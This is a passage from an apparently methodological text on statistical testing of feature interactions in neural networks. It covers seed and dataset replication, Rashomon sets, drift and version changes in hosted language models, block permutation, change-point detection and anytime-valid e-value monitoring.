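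Training runs can be pseudoreplicates too, if a claim covers more datasets than the researcher used. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) trained networks with five seeds on each of four datasets. He measured how strongly each feature interacted with the others early in training, then penalised interactions and measured what remained. The rank correlation between the two measurements averaged 0.25 over the 20 runs, with a p-value of 0.002. But a claim about datasets in general has only four observations to support it, the dataset averages of 0.37, 0.20, 0.39 and 0.05. A t-test on these gives a p-value of about 0.05.

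Cross-validation raises the same problem. *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (2026) predicts how similar two mixtures of odours smell, using tree ensembles trained with five seeds on each of five data splits. It warns against treating the 25 results as independent datasets. Adding features for interactions between molecules raised the average correlation only from 0.78769 to 0.78787, and which version did better depended on the seed.

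### Inputs, training data, seeds and settings

An average contrast varies with the test inputs, the training data and the seed. If the analyst trains S networks on each of D independent datasets, and evaluates every network on n fresh inputs, the variance of the overall average is

σ²_data/D + σ²_seed/(DS) + σ²_input/(DSn)

Extra seeds do not reduce σ²_data/D. In the example, suppose the standard deviation is 0.04 between seeds and, separately, 0.03 between samples of patients. With ten seeds on one dataset, the standard error for a claim about the procedure is about 0.033, which is larger than the estimated interaction of 0.03. With ten datasets and one seed on each, the same amount of training gives a standard error of 0.016. An analyst who wants to generalise to new data should therefore change the data and the seed together.

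Most analysts have only one dataset, so they have to imitate new ones by resampling it. A bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct rows, so networks trained on it may miss interactions that they would learn from the full dataset. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share 75% of their rows, so the resulting networks probably differ less than networks trained on new datasets would.

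Analysts choose settings such as the architecture and regularisation strength rather than drawing them at random. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) found that feature importance varied between types of model as well as within each type. An average across settings would therefore depend on which ones the analyst included, so the analyst can report the contrast separately for each reasonable setting.

| Claim | What to vary | What to hold fixed |
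|---|---|---|
| This network contains the interaction | Test inputs | The network |
| Training on this dataset tends to produce it | Seeds | Training data and settings |
| Training on samples from this hospital tends to produce it | Training data and seeds | Settings |
| The result holds for several designs | Settings, training data and seeds | The list of designs |
| The interaction exists among the hospital's patients | Patients with observed outcomes | The definition and scale |

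A claim about patients needs observed outcomes because retraining exposes variance but not bias.

Retraining with different seeds alone can greatly understate how much a result depends on the training data. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) counted the different groups of people that similarly accurate models would select to receive a scarce resource. In one setting, about 1,000 models that differed only in the order of their training data produced about 55 different selections, while a similar number trained on bootstrap samples produced about 994.

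*Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes* (2026) also found more variation between datasets than between seeds. Its datasets were 24 maps of protein interactions, each for a different tissue. The standard deviation was 0.0305 between tissues and 0.0104 between seeds, so training with more seeds would barely have narrowed the intervals. Neither experiment measured interactions between features. The best way to find out whether datasets or seeds cause more variation in a new application is to run a pilot with a few of each.

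The random choices that a seed controls also differ in how much they matter. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 100 networks for each condition, changing only the starting weights, only the order of the data, only the dropout, or all three. On three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally produced the least agreement about which features mattered for a prediction, even among networks that predicted the same class. Changing all three had a similar effect. An analyst who reshuffles the data but keeps the same starting weights would therefore probably underestimate the variation. On images, the differences between the conditions were much smaller.

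### Equally good models

The Rashomon set is the set of models that predict about as well as a reference model. Its name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Formally, it contains every model f in a chosen class that satisfies

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where L is the expected loss, f* is the reference model and ε is the tolerance. If some of these models contain an interaction and others do not, the problem is underspecified, meaning that the data and the accuracy requirement leave the interaction undetermined.

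Di Cecco's experiments on California house prices show how large such differences can be. He swapped one feature at a time between two data points, computed the four-point contrast and averaged its square. A small penalty on this average during training reduced it by 91%, from 0.855 to 0.073. The mean squared error rose only from 0.370 to 0.378, so the variance explained fell from about 71.7% to 71.1%. On a small wine dataset, a moderate penalty lowered the error for all ten seeds, which suggests that many of the interactions there were overfitting.

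Whether every good model contains an interaction therefore depends on ε. Suppose the best model without the interaction has a loss 0.008 higher than the reference model. It belongs to the Rashomon set if ε is 0.01 but not if ε is 0.001. The test in effect checks whether the interaction lowers the loss by more than ε, and the analyst should choose ε before looking at the scores.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, measured the range of interaction scores across such a set. For a pair of features i and j, their score is

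(rise in loss with both shuffled) − (rise with only i shuffled) − (rise with only j shuffled)

This resembles iLOCO with the sign reversed, but it shuffles features in a trained model instead of retraining without them.

Li and colleagues cannot list every network in the set, so they search for examples. They start with one trained network and multiply one feature by a factor that starts at 1. They raise the factor in steps until the next step would increase the loss by more than ε, then continue with steps a tenth as large. They lower the factor in the same way, then repeat both searches for every other feature. They combine the factors to make many versions of the network, and the lowest and highest scores for each pair of features across these versions give that pair's range.

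They applied this, with ε = 0.05, to a network that predicts reoffending from six features of defendants in Broward County, Florida. For comparison, they trained networks from different starting weights.

| Pair | Range with rescaled inputs | Range with new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Prior offences and juvenile crime | −0.0068 to 0.0026 | −0.00002 to 0.00002 |
| Gender and current charge | −0.0136 to 0.0037 | −0.00002 to 0.00002 |
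| Age and race | −0.0009 to 0.0021 | −0.00001 to 0.00001 |

With both methods, the ranges for all 15 pairs included zero. The ranges from rescaling were about 80 to 480 times as wide as those from new seeds. Li and colleagues consider the wider ranges an advantage of their search, since it explores more of the Rashomon set. But for a claim about the training procedure, the ranges from new seeds are more relevant, because ordinary training does not multiply the inputs of a finished network by arbitrary factors.

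A range also doesn't show how common its extremes are. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, by Li, Barnard and Deng, presents a later method that aims to return a small set of models with diverse explanations, so the share of those models that contain an interaction would not estimate how often training produces it.

Rescaling the features by nonzero factors m₁ and m₂ cannot create or remove an interaction, because f(m₁x₁, m₂x₂) is additive exactly when f(x₁, x₂) is. It can only change how the interaction affects the loss, so a score that crosses zero does not show that the interaction has disappeared.

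The score can be nonzero for an additive function. Suppose a model predicts x₁ + x₂ perfectly, and the features are independent standard normal variables. With root mean squared error, which Li and colleagues use to illustrate their method, shuffling either feature raises the loss by √2 and shuffling both raises it by 2. The score is then 2 − 2√2, or about −0.83. With mean squared error, the score is zero.

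### Agreement between seeds

Few studies directly measure how well rankings of interacting pairs agree between seeds, and most of the evidence concerns single features. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), feature importance rankings from neural networks trained on elite football data with different seeds had an average rank correlation of 0.909. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared features two at a time across 50 retrained models and found that the order of importance was unstable for 23% of the pairs, rising to 37% when the split between training and test data also changed.

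These results are compatible because features of similar importance can often swap ranks even when the overall correlation is high. Interaction scores are likely to be less stable than single-feature scores. If each of the four outputs in a contrast has an independent error with variance v, the effect of a single feature, which is the difference between two outputs, has error variance 2v, while the contrast, which uses all four, has error variance 4v. There are also many more pairs than features, so more pairs have nearly equal scores.

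Di Cecco's experiment provides some evidence on interactions, but it compares two stages of the same run rather than two seeds. The correlation between a feature's early and final interaction strength ranged from −0.26 to 0.81 across runs. With his first seed, the correlation was close to zero on all four datasets, and he initially concluded that early and final strength were unrelated. He found a weak positive relation with the other four seeds.

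A measurement can also be unstable when the network under study stays fixed. *ORBIT-FMIB* (2026) trained auxiliary networks to measure how much information the protein language model ESM-2 carries about combinations of positions in a protein. In the original run, the last layer retained 99% of the peak information about position 39 and 96% of that about positions 39 and 40 together. After the auxiliary networks were retrained, the figures were 90% and 99%, reversing the order. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026) separates such instability into variation across seeds, independent runs and ways of pairing the data for evaluation. When a researcher uses a trained network to measure an interaction, checking the result requires retraining that network too.

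LENS, the method in *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026), tests for replication by training a discovery model and a confirmation model on separate data. For each pair of features, it computes a table of the joint effect that remains after subtracting the features' separate effects. It ranks the pairs by the overall size of the table's values in the discovery model, then checks whether the same pattern appears in the confirmation model. The replication score is 1 if the pattern reappears exactly and 0 if none of it does. A large interaction with a different shape does not count as replication.

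Training the models on separate data is a stricter check than changing only the seed, because a chance pattern in one sample of patients is unlikely to recur in another. But each model trains on only part of the data, and both can still share a bias, such as a poor choice of scale. Two models also provide little evidence of how much a larger group of networks would vary.

### What disagreement means

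Suppose the contrast differs clearly from zero on new inputs in each of ten networks, but is positive in six and negative in four. These results support a claim about the interaction in any one of the networks, but they don't establish an interaction with a consistent sign across training runs. Which conclusion matters depends on whether the claim is about a particular network or about networks trained this way.

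If a hospital uses one of the networks with a negative contrast, that contrast affects its patients' scores. An auditor can report the contrast regardless of the results for the other nine networks, as long as the auditor identifies the network. If the hospital retrains or replaces the network, the auditor has to compute the contrast again.

Four of the ten networks have a negative interaction, so training on these records does not reliably produce a positive one. The average over many seeds might still be positive, and the t-test on the ten contrasts checks that weaker claim.

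For a claim about patients, the disagreement means that the networks provide little evidence about whether the drugs interact or have additive effects. Perhaps so few patients take both drugs that the networks learn different predictions for the combination. Records of more patients on both drugs could supply the missing outcomes, but training with more seeds could not.

Correlated features can make networks seem to disagree more than they do. In the earlier example, the outcome depends on x₁x₃, and x₂ is nearly a copy of x₁. One network may learn x₁x₃ and another x₂x₃, so they rank feature pairs differently even though their predictions are almost the same for ordinary inputs. Changing x₁ and x₂ together and computing their joint contrast with x₃ would reveal the agreement. The networks still disagree about the rare patients for whom x₁ and x₂ differ, and only outcomes from such patients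 can show which network is right.

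## Testing models and data that change over time

A model on a company's servers can change between queries, and a hospital's patient population can change while the analyst is still collecting records. Either change can hide a real interaction or create a false one. Retrained networks may also differ in whether they show an interaction, but each network stays the same while the analyst tests it.

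### Four kinds of change

The tests described so far rely on up to four assumptions:

- **A fixed function:** the model, or the relation in the data source, stays the same throughout.
- **Identically distributed data:** all inputs come from the same population.
- **Exchangeability:** the order of the observations carries no information, so any other order would have been equally likely.
- **A known selection event:** if the data chose the hypothesis, the analyst knows how.

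| Change | Example | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A provider updates a hosted model | A risk score gets new weights overnight | Fixed function |
| The model keeps learning | A risk score adjusts itself after every patient | Fixed function, exchangeability and often a known selection event |
| The inputs drift | Doctors start giving drug B to older patients | Identically distributed data |
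| The outputs vary from call to call | A chatbot answers the same question differently | None, if the distribution is stable and the calls are independent |

A model that keeps learning is the hardest to test because its current state depends on every earlier observation. If two patients had arrived in the opposite order, the model would have treated later patients differently. If it also learns from the records the analyst used to choose a pair of features, the selection depends on the whole learning history, and the selective tests for a fixed network no longer apply.

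When only the inputs drift, the contrast for each patient stays the same, but the average across patients can change. Suppose the contrast between drugs A and B is 4 for patients over 70 and zero for everyone else. If the share of patients over 70 rises from 20% to 60%, the average contrast rises from 0.8 to 2.4. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) distinguishes this kind of drift, called covariate shift, from concept shift, in which the relation between features and outcomes changes. For a claim about the data source, concept shift has the same effect as a model update because it changes the function E[Y | X].

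Variation from call to call is ordinary randomness. Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, and the probabilities vary slightly with the other requests the server is handling. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that the log-probability of each possible next token fluctuated around its average. An analyst can treat the average output as the function and estimate it from repeated calls. If the output is yes or no, 400 independent calls for each of the four combinations give a contrast with a standard error of at most 0.05.

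That calculation fails if the calls share a source of error. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, it misrouted 16% of them. The routing was "sticky", so a user's follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. Four hundred calls in such a session therefore contain much less information than 400 independent ones.

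### How an update creates a false interaction

Suppose a hosted model returns x₁ before an update and 2x₁ after it, where x₁ is the dose of drug A on a standardised scale. The model ignores x₂, which records whether the patient takes drug B. But doctors began to prescribe drug B more often around the time of the update, so 20% of patients take it in the earlier period and 80% in the later one. The analyst pools equal numbers of records from the two periods.

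Of the patients who take drug B, 80% come from the later period. If doses have the same distribution in both periods and are unrelated to drug B within each, the slopes in the pooled data are

with drug B: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8

without drug B: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

The difference of 0.6 looks like an interaction between the drugs, although neither version of the model has one. In general, the false interaction equals the change in slope multiplied by how much larger the share of later records is among patients with drug B than among patients without it. Here that is 1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6. The false interaction disappears if x₂ is unrelated to the period.

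With normally distributed doses and 1,000 records, the standard error is about 0.044, so z is about 14. Collecting more records shrinks the standard error without correcting the estimate. Splitting the records at random does not help either, because both halves contain both periods. If the regression also includes the period and its product with x₁, the coefficient of x₁x₂ falls to zero, and the new product term accounts for the change in slope caused by the update.

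When an analyst chooses the inputs, the order of the queries can cause a similar mistake. Suppose the analyst runs the first three combinations of the two drugs on Monday and the last one on Tuesday. If an update in between adds 3 to every output, the contrast will be 3 points too high. If the analyst instead runs all four combinations together, in random order, and repeats this many times, the shift cancels in every set of four except one that the update interrupts.

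### Evidence from hosted language models

The best-known early study compares two releases of the models behind ChatGPT. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions whether 1,000 numbers were prime. They asked with and without an instruction to reason step by step, which gives a four-cell design for each model:

| Accuracy | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Difference |
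|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% | 24.4 points |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% | 0.1 points |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% | −0.9 points |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% | 15.8 points |

The contrast between the instruction and the version is −24.3 points for GPT-4 and +16.7 for GPT-3.5. On the log-odds scale, the GPT-4 contrast is still about −1.27. However, the June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite, and half the numbers were prime, so its 51% accuracy is close to chance. In the example Chen, Zaharia and Zou print, it ignored the instruction and answered with a single word. The result is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 changed how it followed instructions than that it lost the ability to recognise primes.

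A comparison of versions also needs a measure of how much one version's answers vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when the same researchers repeated a question to one version, the answer differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. Between March and June, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers to another arithmetic task changed, far more than repetition alone would produce.

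Large differences between versions are still common. *The Moving Target* (2026) compares successive generations of open chat models on trustworthiness benchmarks. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points over 40 comparisons, while the change expected from independent sampling alone was 2.2 points. Nearly half of the changes were decreases.

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) used language models to review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share that Claude Opus rated as acceptable was 52 percentage points lower with version 5.5 than with version 4.6, which is seven months older. No paper went from unacceptable to acceptable. When Guo ran the same version again on about two dozen papers, the verdict changed for only one.

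Guo then separated the writing of a review from its scoring. Each version rated the written critiques of both versions, with all scores removed, which again fills four cells. When the scoring version was given only the critique, the interaction between writer and scorer was −20 points in one sample of papers and −12 in another. When it was also given the paper, the interaction was +27 points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 45. The +27 comes from 22 papers, so its size is uncertain, but the change in sign is a good reason to report exactly what a model was given when its interactions were measured.

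These versions have different names, so users can tell that something changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports a reversal in results for ChatGPT-5, whose name stayed the same. In August 2025, shortly after its launch, the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in a benchmark of long conversations. In October, it showed about ten times as much helpful as harmful behaviour. Different teams ran the two tests, so a difference in method could have contributed. But an older model, ChatGPT-4o, gave similar results both times, which makes that explanation less likely.

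Some changes alter only the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces complaints about Claude Code to three such changes, none of which affected the company's API. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes them as a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that deleted its earlier reasoning, and a new limit on answer length. They began and ended on different dates between 4 March and 20 April, so anyone who pooled Claude Code outputs from those seven weeks would have mixed several different systems.

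### Interactions that appear and vanish during training

For a model that keeps learning, the question is whether its interactions change as well as its scores. Quanshi Zhang's research group has followed this during training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions*, take one input, such as a sentence, and mask parts of it. For a set S of parts, they define

I(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

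where T runs over all subsets of S, |S| and |T| are the numbers of parts, and v(T) is the output when only the parts in T are visible. For a pair, this is the four-cell contrast with everything else masked. The order of an interaction is the number of parts in S, so the phrase "raining cats and dogs" can produce an interaction of order four. They also define a corresponding score for "or" relations, such as two words that each make a review negative, and divide the output between the two types so that the interactions are as few and small as possible.

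One study added up the strength of all interactions above a threshold, separately for each order, at successive stages of training. Seven networks trained on six datasets of images, text and 3D shapes all went through the same phases. Before training, when the weights were random, most interactions were of medium order. Early training weakened these and the higher-order ones until almost only low-order interactions were left. Later, interactions of gradually higher order appeared. The gap between training and test loss stayed small in the early phase and began to widen soon after the later phase started.

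The number of possible sets at each order probably explains part of the starting pattern. Ten words form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one, so random outputs will give the middle orders the largest totals. The later pattern is harder to explain this way. It fits the group's view that high-order interactions tend to reflect overfitting, although test accuracy was still rising when these interactions appeared. A follow-up, *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), found the phases in more networks and concluded that networks learn useful and overfitted features at the same time.

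The totals combine all interactions of one order, so they cannot show whether the interaction between a particular pair persists. To check this for drugs A and B, an analyst can save the network at intervals during training and compute the contrast for each saved copy. The copies are successive states of one network, so they do not replace retraining with new seeds. Results from early copies may also not hold for the final network. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found that a tiny change to the weights has chaotic effects early in training but not later.

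These networks started from random weights and trained on fixed datasets, so the experiments do not show how quickly interactions change in a deployed model that learns from its users.

### Explanations for data streams

Researchers who work with data streams, in which observations arrive one at a time and the model learns from each, have developed explanations that change with the model. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (2022) measures how much the error rises when a feature's value is replaced by one from an earlier observation. *iSAGE* (2023) does the same job for SAGE values, which use Shapley's method to divide a model's predictive performance among its features. Both keep a running average:

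new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest value

With α = 0.001, one of the settings in the *iSAGE* experiments, observations from before a change still have 37% of the weight after 1,000 new ones and 5% after 3,000. Halving α makes the estimate steadier but doubles the time it takes to reflect the change. No setting avoids this trade-off, because a method that reacts immediately to a change also reacts to noise.

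For each new observation, the *iSAGE* procedure has the model predict the outcome, then updates the explanation, and then trains the model on that observation. Every observation is therefore new to the model when it enters the explanation, which avoids one of the problems with models that keep learning. In a test of iPFI, the rule that generated the outcomes changed after 10,000 observations. iPFI's estimates adjusted quickly and stayed close to values recomputed on whole intervals of data.

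Both methods score single features, so they do not detect interactions. An analyst could apply the same running average to a four-cell contrast, which would take four model runs per observation. The average would reflect recent observations, but the analyst would still need a test to distinguish a change in the interaction from noise.

### Recording versions and testing within them

The simplest way to handle model updates is to record the model version with every output and test for the interaction in each version separately. In the example with the doubled slope, both tests correctly find no interaction. The analyst can average the contrasts if they agree across versions, but if they differ, the average does not describe any version that was in use. Each separate test also has less data, so with four equally long periods, its standard error is twice that of the pooled estimate.

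A model's behaviour can change while its version name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports changes between June and August under the most specific name that the provider offered. One of its measures halved while a closely related one did not move, so a single summary score could have missed the change. How often the model reasoned before answering also changed. It reasoned in 59% of runs in June, but in 100% when the study later tried to restore the June behaviour with the highest effort setting. The study advises researchers to record dates and the answers to a fixed set of test questions as well as the model's name.

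Keeping records doesn't let an analyst run a model version that the provider has withdrawn. During the work for *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), Google's Gemini endpoints changed twice, and earlier versions became unavailable as new ones appeared. An analyst who may need another contrast later has to collect the outputs for it while the version is still available, or use a model whose weights are public.

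### Block permutation

A permutation test compares the observed result with results from shuffled data. In the pooled example, an analyst might shuffle the column for drug B across all 1,000 records and recompute the difference in slopes. Shuffling breaks the link between drug B and the period, so the shuffled differences centre on zero and the observed difference of 0.6 looks highly significant.

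Block permutation shuffles the column only within each period. Eighty per cent of the later patients still take drug B after every shuffle, so the shuffled differences centre on 0.6, and the observed value is typical of them. The period does not have to be an input to the model, but the analyst has to know roughly when the update happened, because a block that mixes records from before and after it brings back part of the false interaction.

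Shuffling also removes any main effect of drug B and any link between drug B and the dose within a period. If either exists, the analyst has to account for it first, for example by shuffling the residuals of an additive model that also lets the slope of x₁ differ between periods. Small blocks also limit the test, because a block of three records has only six possible orders.

When calls within a session depend on each other, as with sticky routing, the analyst should keep each session whole and shuffle the x₂ labels across sessions. Suppose there are eight sessions, four with x₂ = 0 and four with x₂ = 1, and the analyst estimates the effect of x₁ in each. The labels can be assigned in 70 ways, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014, however many calls each session contains.

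### Finding an unannounced change

If the date of an update is unknown, the analyst can look for it with a change-point test. The test compares the observations before and after each possible date and keeps the largest difference. As when testing the strongest of many feature pairs, the null distribution must also consist of maxima, usually computed from shuffled data.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues test for changes in a model using the log-probabilities of a single output token. They average each token's log-probability over each of two sets of calls, take the mean absolute difference between the sets, and compute a p-value by permutation. In tests with altered open models, this method could detect one step of additional training. They then followed 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers offer a model), some for four months or more, comparing adjacent windows of 24 hourly calls.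 They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, but no provider confirmed any of them. The threshold, 12 standard deviations above the recent average, was a practical choice with no stated error rate.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Their method searches for prompts on which two answers are almost exactly tied. When the model always picks its most likely token, a tiny change in the weights is enough to break the tie, so an answer that used to alternate becomes constant. They followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a provider's public announcement that it had replaced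 the model with an entirely different one. This rate is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, but the endpoints were cheap ones and the criteria differed, so it does not show that changes have become more frequent. The researchers counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, so they would miss brief faults.

An alarm from either method shows only that some output changed. The analyst has to recompute the contrast to find out whether the interaction changed too. It is best to find the change with separate prompts, as these methods do. If the analyst uses the contrasts to choose the date and then tests them within the resulting periods, the choice of date is a selection event that needs its own correction.

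### Tests that allow repeated looks

Monitoring means testing repeatedly, which raises the chance of a false alarm just as testing many pairs does. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem because they are valid only at a sample size fixed in advance, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes. An analyst who checks every day and stops at the first significant result breaks that condition.

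Anytime-valid methods keep their error guarantee however often the analyst checks the data. Most of them use e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a fair game. Formally, an e-value is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis holds.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that each new contrast is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever came before. The analyst starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 after every positive contrast and by 0.8 after every negative one. The expected factor is ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. A result called Ville's inequality, which *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) uses for its stopping rule, then gives

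P(the capital ever exceeds 1/a) ≤ a

for any error level a. For a 5% level, the analyst can watch continuously and reject the null hypothesis as soon as the capital exceeds 20.

This freedom reduces the test's power. With 60 positive contrasts out of 100, the capital is 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5, which is below the 20 needed to reject the null hypothesis. The sign test described earlier would reject it on the same count, but only if the analyst had fixed the sample size at 100 in advance. If 60% of contrasts are in fact positive, the capital takes about 150 inputs on average to reach 20.

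Multiplying e-values is valid only if each one is fair given everything that came before. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) notes that the average of two e-values is always an e-value, while their product is an e-value if they are independent. Delayed outcomes can make the product invalid. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that the simple product fails for forecasts more than one step ahead. A hospital that predicts bleeding within 30 days and updates its test daily would face the same problem, because the outcome periods overlap.

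*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies e-values to hosted models. Every few hours, the system sends 800 short requests, compares the answers with a baseline sample using a permutation test, and combines the p-values over time. After detecting a change, it uses the latest sample as the new baseline. In controlled tests, it detected a new model, new software and lower numerical precision at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a slight reduction in the randomness setting.

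Every comparison in this system uses the same baseline, so an unusual baseline would lower all the later p-values. Multiplying e-values calculated from those p-values could then exaggerate the evidence, and Leshin and colleagues do not specify how they combine the e-values. They also found that one provider's endpoint triggered an alarm at almost every check, and they acknowledge that varying hardware and server load can make it hard to tell a change from constant instability.

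### A moving target stays a moving target

Anytime-valid methods control the error from repeated looks, but the interaction itself can still change over time. In the betting example, a capital above 20 is evidence that the contrasts tended to be positive at some point. If the provider later removes the interaction in an update, that evidence remains valid for the earlier model but does not describe the current one.

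An interaction that appears late also takes longer to detect. After 500 inputs without an interaction, the capital has typically shrunk to about 0.00004. If 60% of contrasts are positive from then on, the capital takes about 650 more inputs to reach 20, compared with 150 if the interaction had been present from the start. Starting a new bet at regular intervals shortens the delay, but the analyst has to divide the starting capital among the bets to keep the overall error at 5%.

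Confidence sequences, which are intervals valid at every sample size at once, have the same limitation. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a study of monitoring for credit models, points out that one family of them covers a constant parameter, and no such constant exists if the contrast is 4 before an update and zero after it. Other confidence sequences follow the running average, which is 2 after equally long periods before and after the update, although neither version has a contrast of 2. In the pooled example, a sequence for the difference in slopes would narrow around 0.6 and exclude zero. Its error guarantee would hold, but the conclusion would be wrong for both versions. The analyst should therefore start a new sequence for each recorded version and, if a false alarm in any version would matter, divide the permitted error among the sequences.
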